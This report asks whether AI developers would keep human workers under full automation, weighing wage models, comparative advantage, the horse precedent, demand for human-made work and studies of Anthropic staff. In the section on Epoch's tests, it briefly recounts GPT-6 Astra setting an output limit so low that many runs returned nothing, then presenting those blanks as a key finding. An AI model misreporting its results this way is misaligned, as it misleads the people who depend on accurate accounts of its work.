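# Would AI developers keep human workers? Whether a fully automated economy has a stable endpoint

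## What full automation means and what its developers promise

Several companies that build advanced AI want it to take over work that people are now paid to do. Their nearest target is knowledge work, meaning paid work that people do mainly by thinking, writing, calculating and communicating, and that they can do through a computer. Some aim to automate all work, including physical work. If one of these companies succeeds in replacing all knowledge work, what happens to the people it replaces, including those who helped it succeed?

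Supporters of full automation answer by describing an economy in which machines do the work, output grows many times over, and people live well without wages. "Promised land" is a fair label for this end state, since the case for it rests on argument rather than experience. Whether it would last is a harder question than whether it would arrive, because people who earn nothing by working must live on what they own and what others agree to pay them, and either source could fail.

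In this report, "AI developers" means the companies developing AI, along with their owners and managers. It does not include the programmers they employ, who may themselves be replaced.

### Three states of automation

Talk of AI "taking jobs" conflates three situations: AI doing most of the tasks in an office job, AI doing all knowledge work, and full automation. Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task, including physical ones, at least as well and as cheaply as people.

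The gaps between these are wide because a job is rarely a single task. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson describe every job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads X-rays but also consults patients, coordinates with other doctors and manages staff. One of their cases is the inventory clerk, who forty years ago examined stock, kept the records and computed prices. Software and handheld scanners then took over the tracking and pricing, leaving the clerk mainly counting and stocking.

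Now suppose that AI does most of the desk work that is still there. It reorders goods, answers suppliers' emails and drafts the weekly report. The clerk checks the output, works out why the records and the shelf disagree, rings the supplier who sent the wrong pallets, and walks the aisles. The warehouse may need fewer clerks, but it needs some. Once AI can do all knowledge work, the checking and the phone calls go too. The clerk can still count and lift, and may have to compete for that work with former accountants and programmers. Under full automation a machine counts and lifts as well as the clerk does, for no more money, and the bundle is empty. (For an accounting clerk, whose bundle holds almost nothing physical, it is empty one stage earlier.)

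That definition requires machines to do the work "as cheaply" as people, so a robot that can stock shelves but costs more per hour than a clerk does not bring full automation. Cost also matters for office work, because AI systems run on computing capacity, which is scarce and has a price.

A job can also survive partial automation but get worse. Autor and Thompson report that between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%, and inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment grew 175%. They argue that software took over the accounting clerks' easy tasks, so fewer people qualified for the remaining work, and the inventory clerks' hard tasks, so more people qualified. Across 303 American occupations over the same period, they find that when the expertise a job requires rises by one standard deviation, its wages rise by 18%.

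This is good evidence about partial automation but much weaker evidence about full automation, because the mechanism works by changing the value of the remaining tasks, and full automation leaves none. Autor and Thompson treat full automation as a separate scenario, in which machines remove the economic value of human expertise. They see difficulties in that scenario for social organisation, the distribution of income and the stability of democracy.

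### What the developers say they want

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as likely marking the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Because the charter's definition covers most work rather than all of it, a system could meet it and still leave a good deal of work to people, including nearly everything the inventory clerk does on foot.

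OpenAI's leaders reject full automation as a goal. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," write Altman and Pachocki (2026) in *Built for broad benefit*, the company's plan. They call that future unfulfilling and dangerous, and they expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing. The same plan lists an automated AI researcher as the company's first goal. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its human staff. The two positions are compatible only if people still have a real role in setting direction after machines take over much of the research. Altman and Pachocki do not say how many people would have that role or whether they would be paid for it. A few weeks earlier, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised "universal prosperity" and added that governments may need to consider new economic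 models so that everyone can share in the gains. He would have less reason to write that if he expected wages to keep supporting most households.

Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, aims for the full automation that OpenAI rejects. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in 2025 to build practice environments, tests and training data for AI. The company declared in its launch statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*, that its purpose was to enable "the full automation of all work". "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu told an event in San Francisco, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). The company is targeting white-collar jobs for now, starting with software engineering, and plans to turn to physical work later.

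The founders hold that none of this is really a choice. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that societies end up building any technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage. It cites simultaneous inventions (Hall and Héroult both found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886) and nuclear weapons, which countries went on stockpiling despite efforts to limit their spread. It attributes the apparent exceptions to special circumstances: nuclear power had ready substitutes, and human cloning would take decades to bring benefits. Even if much of this is right, it settles little, because evidence that people will build a technology doesn't show who will receive the income from it, and the founders themselves accept that governments may delay or regulate its use.

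*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) says that wages may collapse but people will prosper on investments, rents and government payments. It adds, "Our goal is to realize this future as soon as possible." The company set out to automate software engineering first, and both essays close with a notice that it is hiring software engineers.

Mechanize is not an outlier among AI developers. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of developing AGI. He argues that their commercial aim is a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output, which a developer captures by removing the cost of labour. In his account, a company could replace people wholesale with a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, whereas a system that lacks one of these still needs a person to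 direct it or fill its gaps. Aguirre wants governments to stop AGI, so this is an opponent's interpretation of the companies' motives.

Forecasters disagree about how far AI will replace workers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, identifies a camp that expects AI to replace workers without overturning civilisation. Some in that camp foresee only partial automation, while others foresee nearly complete automation, with people remaining in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers. The latter forecast includes no assurance about how well they would live.

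### How far the systems have come

By late 2026 AI systems do many office tasks. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, researching a question on the web and formatting a legal document. AI systems do less well when tested on whole pieces of work. Epoch AI, the research group where Mechanize's founders used to work, gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output by the standard it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a human had submitted it.

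The models often failed because of poor judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models being tested. But Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest flagships, and again none met the employee standard.

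The Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of the open market, because human judges compare an AI system's work on real freelance projects, from architecture to video, with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% when the index first appeared less than a year before. The result predates the autumn's models, so it probably understates what AI can do now. Success rates were no lower on projects that had taken a human longer, which is evidence against the idea that long jobs are safe from automation.

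Physical work lags, though the gap is closing fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports tests by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled a two-armed robot. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials across 16 manipulation tasks, against 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts.

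Payroll data show only slight signs of this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), which draws on records from American firms that use the payroll company ADP, reports a "modest" overall difference in employment trends between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and a noticeable one among workers aged 22 to 25. Employment trends correlate with how much people in an occupation use AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they use it as an assistant.

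### Wages, and what sets them

That last distinction is an old one in economics, and it needs a little vocabulary.

A worker's marginal product is the extra output an employer gains by adding that worker. If a fifth baker raises a bakery's output from 400 loaves a day to 460, her marginal product is 60 loaves. This limits the wage the bakery can gain by paying. If it clears $2 a loaf after flour and fuel, it gains by hiring her at any wage under $120 a day and loses at any wage above that. Subsistence is the minimum a person needs to stay alive. If food and shelter cost $30 a day and the best wage on offer is $25, she can have a job and still not be able to live on it. Barnett and colleagues accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence, so the concern includes jobs that pay too little to live on as well as unemployment.

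The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to pay for human work. In a country that earns $100 billion and pays $60 billion of it for work, the share is 60%. The labour share can fall while workers grow richer. If that country's income rises tenfold and the share drops to 10%, total pay rises by two thirds, from $60 billion to $100 billion. If the share drops to 3% instead, total pay halves to $30 billion. Predicting wages therefore requires a forecast of the labour share as well as of growth, even if the growth is enormous.

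A worker's marginal product depends on the other inputs around her. An input complements labour when more of it makes a worker's contribution more valuable, and substitutes for labour when it does her job instead. Barnett and colleagues illustrate the difference with the cleaning of a dirty room. A vacuum cleaner complements the cleaner because it lets her clean more rooms in a day. A humanoid robot that cleans by itself is a substitute, and a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms without a human cleaner. The person with the vacuum remains a bottleneck, because she limits the output of the whole process however fast the other steps become. The robot removes that bottleneck, so the three founders expect substitutes to prevail in the long run.

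A substitute and a complement are often the same machine at different dates or for different people, although the illustration makes them look like different machines. The warehouse scanner substituted for the experienced clerk's arithmetic and complemented the newcomer who had never learned it. An AI system that handles two thirds of an analyst's tasks can make the analyst more valuable, because the remaining third now supports far more output. If the same system improves until it handles the rest, it becomes a substitute. An employee who finds AI helpful today can therefore infer very little about how tasks will be divided next year.

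### Three questions about the people replaced

What happens to people after automation involves three separate questions, and arguments often go wrong by answering one and treating the others as answered too.

Whether people are still needed is a question about production and demand. People might still be worth employing at something, the machines might depend on them for construction and repair, or developers might rely on their spending and savings. People can also stop being needed at different times, as the two clerks do, and any one person can stop being needed long before full automation.

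Whether developers and other owners would keep people whose work they did not need depends on people's leverage and the owners' promises, rather than on productivity. People have leverage if they can withhold something the owners need or harm the owners' interests. The promises matter only if the owners are willing and able to keep them. One of these promises is "universal prosperity". It may be sincere, but a company competing with others might not be able to afford it.

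A generous settlement in the first year of full automation is weak evidence that it will still hold in the fiftieth. An arrangement is a stable endpoint only if nobody able to change it would gain by doing so, and if it can recover from ordinary shocks such as a recession, a change of government or a change of ownership. One owner's kindness does not meet that test, because owners die, sell their businesses, and lose ground to rivals who spend less on being kind.

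## When a human worker is still worth employing

The question of whether people will still be needed can mean three things: whether a person can produce something, whether production would stop without people, or whether a person produces enough to live on. For example, a clerk might do useful work even though production could continue without her and her pay would be too low to live on.

Workers can earn too little to live on even when production is impossible without them. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) describes an economy whose machines run only if a worker switches them on every morning. The economy needs very few workers for this, and if millions of people can do it, competition for the job drives the wage below subsistence.

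Korinek and Juelfs call labour "strongly" redundant when machines can do every valuable task for less than it costs to keep a human worker alive. Labour is "weakly" redundant when the competitive wage is below that cost, even if some jobs still require a person. Weak redundancy depends on how many people are looking for work as well as on the machines, so a benefit generous enough to let many of them stop looking could raise the wage again.

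### Comparative advantage and its ceiling

The best-known reason to expect jobs to survive even if machines are better than people at everything comes from trade theory. The economics writer Noah Smith explains it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he wrote for Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026. The argument starts from the fact that computing capacity, or compute, is finite, so compute used for one job can't be used for another at the same time.

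In Smith's example, one unit of compute can run either an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI electrical engineer that produces $2,000 of work in the same hour. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value it gives up, and whoever has the lowest opportunity cost for a task has the comparative advantage in it. In this example, the human doctor has the comparative advantage in medicine despite being worse than the AI at everything.

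Smith argues that cheaper and more plentiful compute never ends this, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable things to do with it. Some recent evidence supports him. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though the market had far more chips by then, and better ones. Smarter models had made each hour of computing more valuable.

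But comparative advantage guarantees only that a person has something to offer, not what wage they will get. An employer will pay no more for an hour of human work than it would cost to do the same work with compute. To get $200 worth of medicine from the AI, a clinic would need a fifth of a unit of compute, which could otherwise earn $400 in engineering. So no employer would pay the doctor more than $400 for the hour.

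Suppose an accounting clerk needs $1 for every hour she works to stay alive, and the cost of replicating her work, which caps her wage, keeps falling. When replicating an hour of her work costs $20, she can earn up to $20 and live well. When it costs $2, she can still get by. When it costs 20 cents, she is as good a clerk as before, and an employer would gain by hiring her at 19 cents, but she would need more than five hours' pay to cover one hour's living costs. She can do useful work at all three prices, but the employer could always get it done without her.

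Korinek and Juelfs consider a version of Moore's law in which the cost of machines that replace people halves every two years. At that pace the ceiling drops from $20 to the clerk's $1 in under nine years, and to 20 cents in a little over thirteen.

The dollar figures can mislead, though, because the clerk's cost of living may fall along with her wage. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of a shoemaker who competes with machines. The price of shoes collapses, but so do the prices of the things the shoemaker buys, so an hour of shoemaking may still buy a good deal. If food, rent and heating became a hundred times cheaper along with the clerk's work, she would be no worse off. Korinek and Juelfs accept this, and argue that labour becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence. They expect that to happen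 if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into output. The clerk may then be unable to live on her wage if something she must buy stays expensive.

Trade theory also assumes that dealing with the other party costs nothing. In his conversation with Patel, the economist Philip Trammell agreed that this may stop being true of human workers. Firms may organise production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than a person and exchange information in forms no person can read. A human who does a tenth of the job could then slow down the whole job or lower its quality. If the clerk's hour saves $2 of compute but adds $3 of delay and checking, the firm loses money even if she works for free.

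### Restrepo's model of an economy that runs on compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what the ceiling does to a whole economy. He is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. For each kind of work, his model has one equation:

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

*X* is the amount of work done, *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. If α is 50, 100 units of compute do as much as two workers. Because the equation adds labour and compute, either can do the job alone. An infinite α would mean no amount of compute could do the work.

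Restrepo makes two large assumptions, that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, including physical work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary (or accessory) work. Bottleneck work must expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price soars. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and defence. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges and academic economists as examples.

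Compute ends up doing all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Comparative advantage might suggest leaving some bottlenecks to humans permanently, but the number of humans is fixed. If people alone supplied a fixed amount of one essential thing while AI produced more and more of everything else, that thing would limit total output, and it would be worth moving compute there. Some supplementary work may still be done only by humans.

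From then on, a worker in a bottleneck job is worth the compute she saves. If replicating an hour of anyone's work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit adds 40 cents of output, everyone earns $20 an hour. With 100 workers and 5,000 units of compute, output is $4,000 an hour and the workers receive half. If compute rises to 495,000 units, output rises to $200,000 an hour. The workers still earn $20 each, but their combined share falls to 1%.

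So the labour share falls toward zero while wages stay constant. In this model the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant above zero, so its opportunity cost does not keep rising as Smith claims. Better algorithms do not push that value to zero. If they halve the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit produces twice as much, and a task that took 50 units at 40 cents takes 25 at 80 cents, which is still $20.

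The ceiling on wages also applies to supplementary work. Restrepo explains that when a supplementary job isn't automated, it is because people do it for less than it would cost to replicate their work with compute.

His most hopeful result is that workers as a group earn more than they did before AI. If 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than what they had been earning outside, the economy would have been wasting their labour, which competitive markets should not allow. So total wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones. An individual's wages can still drop sharply, for instance when AI becomes able to do the last task that only people with her skill could do.

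The results don't all depend on the same assumptions, so a reader can reject one and keep others:

| Result | What it depends on | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute takes on all bottleneck work | Compute can replicate every kind of work, and its supply has no limit | An essential job that only people can do |
| Wages cannot exceed the cost of replication | Employers are free to use compute instead | Laws or tastes that require a human |
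| The labour share falls towards zero | Compute keeps growing and the human population does not keep up | A lasting cap on compute |
| Total wages stay above their old level | Markets are competitive, and labour and compute are the only scarce inputs | Competition for land or energy |

The labour share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹ as of 2023. Several billion brains still perform far more than that. He also cites an estimate that computing could ultimately reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which point human brains would provide a negligible share of the total.

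*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses a different model. In it, labour income need not disappear as the share of tasks machines can do nears 100%, if technology makes the remaining human work productive enough or capital builds up fast enough around that work.

### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

In Restrepo's model, workers keep their wages because nothing they need runs short. Barnett (2025), a co-founder of Mechanize, drops that assumption in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI.

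He starts with the standard claim that in a competitive market a wage equals the worker's marginal product. He then adds diminishing returns, meaning each extra worker contributes less than the one before if the supply of everything else stays the same. In his formula, output is *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *A* is the level of technology, and *a* and *b* are positive fractions that add up to no more than 1. The wage is therefore *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ. Since *a* − 1 is negative, more labour means lower wages.

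Barnett counts AGI as labour in the formula because he defines it as technology that can replace a person in any job. Machines have normally counted as capital, and more capital raises wages, but those machines mostly complemented labour, whereas AGI would substitute for it. Barnett also assumes that AI workers will multiply much faster than the capital they work with. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. On these assumptions, labour outgrows capital and wages crash.

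Barnett admits that this version is too simple, since AI would also help to build the railways. If labour and capital grow by the same proportion and *a* + *b* equals 1, wages don't change. His long-run argument therefore depends on an essential input that investment can't expand, and he proposes land and energy. If labour has an exponent of 0.5, capital 0.3 and land 0.2, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital on the same land cuts wages by 60%. A millionfold increase cuts them by 94%.

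In a purely human economy, when wages drop below subsistence, workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. AI removes this floor on wages, because its owners can keep adding to the supply of labour until the wage no longer covers the energy an AI system uses. That energy could cost much less than feeding a person.

One objection is that technology also improves. Before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew while the amount of farmland stayed fixed, which kept most people near subsistence. Afterwards, innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose for two centuries, and AI might speed up innovation further. Barnett thinks this is plausible for many years after AGI arrives, but argues that it can't go on forever because physics sets limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms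 in the observable universe.

That reply is good for the very long run but poor for this century. A hundred years of 1% growth multiplies productivity by 2.7, which is physically possible. Yet Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Over 20 years, at least, his case has to rest on physical capital failing to keep up with AI, the step he calls imprecise. The odds, which he presents as guesses, are about wages and not living standards.

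The other main objection is that compute is scarce. Barnett answers that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. Korinek and Juelfs similarly argue that trade theory takes each country's workers as given and leaves out whether they are worth the cost of keeping alive.

Smith argues in Noahpinion that comparative advantage protects people if the scarce resource is one that only AI uses, such as chips. It doesn't protect them if AI and people need the same scarce energy and land, because the owners of AI could bid up the price of both beyond what people can pay. Similar things have happened on a smaller scale. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think that growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

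The dispute is largely about which resource runs short first. Smith leans towards chips, citing a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He now also wants legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use, which suggests that the market alone might not protect people. Restrepo concedes that his hopeful result about wages fails if land or energy is scarce, since workers in the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He expects AI to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and land rents taken together would still rise. That would benefit workers who own land more than those who rent.

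### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance, as horses did after tractors arrived. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) counted almost 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The rate of decline increased, with the number falling by 44% from 1920 to 1940, 46% from 1940 to 1950, and 57% from 1950 to 1958.

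Horses could pull as well as they had before tractors arrived. In 1956, horse-drawn machines still planted about 12% of the corn and cotton acreage, mainly on small farms that could not justify a tractor, as one would expect from comparative advantage. But about two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days that year, and they had to feed them every day. A 1943 study in the American South found that a tractor cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules. Between 1948 and 1958, about 40% of the horses and mules that left farms were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

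The decline of working horses is a fair warning about what can happen to the value of work. Horses could still produce something when they were no longer worth their keep. Noahpinion adds that urban land for stables and the human time needed to look after horses became too expensive, because both had better uses. Food was a smaller problem, since calories were getting cheaper.

The comparison with horses is much weaker as a forecast of what will happen to people. A horse's owner received its marginal product and decided whether to keep feeding it. A person can own land or shares and live on the income when her labour is worth nothing. She can also vote or riot. AI Frontiers recalls the Swing riots of 1830, when English farm labourers who had lost their winter work to threshing machines smashed the machines and burned buildings. The unrest added to the pressure for the Reform Act of 1832,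 but the precedent is awkward because the Act gave the vote to the middle class rather than to the labourers who had rioted.

According to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, the number of horses in America reached its low point in the 1970s and has slowly recovered since, long after tractors replaced horses in the fields. Horses are still numerous because people like having them, and their number depends on how many people want.

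### Work that buyers want a human to do

People pay to hear another person sing, and many would pay extra for a human nurse. When the human is part of what the customer is buying, a machine that does the job equally well is still a different product. Horses had no such advantage over tractors, because nobody paid more for corn grown with a horse-drawn plough.

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects spending to move towards the "relational sector", which includes care, teaching, therapy, hospitality, performance and crafts. He compares this to the shift away from farming, which employed 40% of American workers around 1900 and employs under 2% today (Fortune, 2026). Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money on other things. Imas cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such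 shifts between industries to rising incomes. He notes that richer households already spend disproportionately on dining out, entertainment and education, and that relational work employs nearly 50 million people in the United States.

He also has evidence from an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human and 21% to the value of one made by AI. This suggests that people see AI's work as reproducible even when only one copy exists. But the experiment only covered art prints, and nobody knows whether the result carries over to nursing homes.

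Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic" for jobs in which customers prefer a human, and they list three conditions for these jobs to last. Customers must be able to tell a human from a machine, and they must have enough income to pay for the human's work. They must also keep preferring the human even if the machine has a better record. That preference may be hard to defend if a human judge's rulings are more biased than a machine's.

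Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough gap in quality. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a superhuman team of experts that knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. In his model, the human touch is just a reason for α to be high. If some customers will accept only a person, α is infinite for that work and his ceiling on wages disappears. Even then, labour keeps a substantial share of income only if the amount people will pay for the human touch keeps rising as the economy grows.

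Trust in human workers seems a weaker reason to keep employing them than affection for them, because a good safety record would wear away distrust of a machine's competence but not a preference for human company. People may refuse for a while to let AI judge cases or run companies, and the law often requires a licensed human who can take the blame. Talking to Patel, Trammell called these barriers transitional, arguing that political systems have changed many times and that more efficient ones tend to prevail.

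Trammell gives the best case on both sides of how much of an economy demand for human work could support in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers whose satisfaction is 10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ), where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human-made ones. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human ones no more than 1, so these people have only a mild taste for human-made goods. If *L* stays at 1, they spend about 9% of their money on human work when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and almost 99% when *K* is 10. The share rises because additional machine goods add less and less satisfaction, so their price collapses, while human work remains as scarce as before.

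Trammell nevertheless thinks that the labour share will probably fall towards zero, because the formula leaves out new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would then spend everything on singers. Today people spend almost nothing on singers, because they have invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. AI would invent more. Enjoying human services also takes time, which doesn't grow with the economy. Plenty of people would pay not to sit through a mediocre film, and a human performance may come to seem mediocre beside whatever AI devises. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP today, and that wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%.

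Trammell's 0.6% of GDP and Imas's 50 million jobs are far apart, and neither measures how much more people would pay for a human once a machine was just as good. Trammell's figure leaves out care and teaching altogether, while most of the nurses, teachers and waiters Imas counts have their jobs at least partly because no machine can do them yet. Nobody has measured that premium, and Imas, who told Patel that economists lack the data, proposed surveys to collect it. He claims that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, but not that the labour share will hold up.

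Even a small share of national income could pay workers more than they earn now if the economy grew enough. If labour's share started at 60%, national income grew twentyfold and people spent 5% of it on human work, total pay would rise by two thirds. If they spent only 0.6% of it, total pay would fall by four fifths. The pay may also be unevenly spread. Forethought raises the possibility that a few star entertainers take most of it. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* foresees people getting relational work through their relationships, which would disadvantage anyone without the right ones.

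People also need income to buy human services. In Patel's picture, people who sell services to one another, such as baristas and their customers, spend part of their income on machine-made goods. Machines don't buy human services in return, so these people have less to spend on one another each time round unless they own some of the machines or receive payments from those who do.

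## What people contribute to building and maintaining the systems

People might remain indispensable even to owners who don't value human company, because AI systems depend on human work. In Restrepo's model, one essential job that only people can do is enough to stop compute from taking over. The AI industry is a good place to look for such a job, since people there still train, direct, check and house the systems and take legal responsibility for them.

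### The work people do for AI systems

AI models learn from text, images and code that people have produced, and then from people's judgments of the models' answers. Specialists write problems, grade solutions and, at companies such as Mechanize, build environments in which a model can practise a task many times. These contributions show a model what good work looks like. A developer can store much of this material and reuse it without paying again, and some newer methods rely on it less. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), for example, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

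People also decide what to build. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and interviewed 53 of them, for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They gave Claude, the company's model, work ranging from debugging to new features, but kept high-level design and tasks that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. Many said this boundary kept changing. The Decoder reported that by June 2026 Anthropic was attributing only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions" to people. That percentage counts choosing a file format the same as choosing what the next model should be, so people could make only a few percent of the decisions and still set most of the direction.

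People check AI's work to catch errors before anyone builds on them. More than half of the people in the 2025 survey said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which a talented junior might have made and only someone with experience would have stopped. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, similarly says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, so human oversight is most valuable there. But checking is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than doing the work oneself, and the engineers mostly delegated tasks where it did.

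People also do the physical work. Construction crews build data centres, power plants and chip factories, and technicians replace the pumps, cables and processors that fail. Building a data centre takes far more people than running it, so a pause in construction would end many of these jobs even if robots could do none of the work.

Finally, somebody has to bear legal responsibility. When an engineer signs off the plans for a bridge, its users know whom to sue if it falls down, and a court can fine or jail her. A court can't jail an AI model, so the need for legal responsibility may keep humans in the process for a long time, though not many of them. If the law allows one person to sign ten thousand AI decisions a day, her position resembles that of the worker in Korinek and Juelfs's example who switches on the machines every morning. Unlike the need for physical repairs, the need for a signature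 is also something a legislature can remove, either by abolishing the requirement or by accepting a company's insurance instead.

### The arithmetic of the last human step

Suppose an engineering design takes a team 100 hours, and AI takes over 90 hours of that work. The team still has to spend ten hours on each design, so even if the AI does its part instantly, the team can finish at most ten designs in the time one used to take.

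If people keep a fraction *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, output rises by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *h* at 10%, an AI ten times as fast as people multiplies output by 5.3, one a hundred times as fast by 9.2, and an infinitely fast one by ten.

When AI does most of a job, the remaining human hours become very valuable. If a design sells for $10,000 and takes 100 hours of human work, each hour brings in $100. If AI then does 90 of those hours' work for $500 in compute, $9,500 is left for the other ten, so the firm could pay up to $950 an hour and still break even. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this argument in May 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that the last 10% of a job "expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. A month later he argued that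 lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

He could be right both times. The $950 depends on clients wanting ten times as many designs at the old price. If they want only three times as many, three tenths of the designers can supply them all, and the others will bid the pay down. The $950 also depends on the work in the last ten hours being difficult, because if anyone can do it, other people will take it up.

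New human steps can also appear, which can slow the fall in *h* or even reverse it for a while. Staff in Anthropic's 2025 survey estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work nobody would have done otherwise, and some of it needed checking.

If the share of work that needs people keeps falling, the limit on output rises to twenty times the old level at 5% and a hundred times at 1%. At 1%, the firm needs only one human hour to complete a $10,000 design, and on the same assumptions that hour is worth $9,500. If a new model can do that hour's work for $20 of compute, the worker's hour is worth at most $20, and output no longer depends on human labor but on how much compute and energy the firm can get.

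Her pay therefore rises faster and faster until it collapses, and she can't tell from the rise that the collapse is coming. A high wage for the remaining steps also makes the collapse come sooner, because every AI developer has the most reason to automate the step worth $9,500 an hour next.

### What Anthropic found when it studied its own staff

The most detailed evidence about these remaining steps comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of one AI developer. The researchers combined the company's employment records with logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messages and interviewers' notes on job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees. They think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers because it has rebuilt its workflows around AI.

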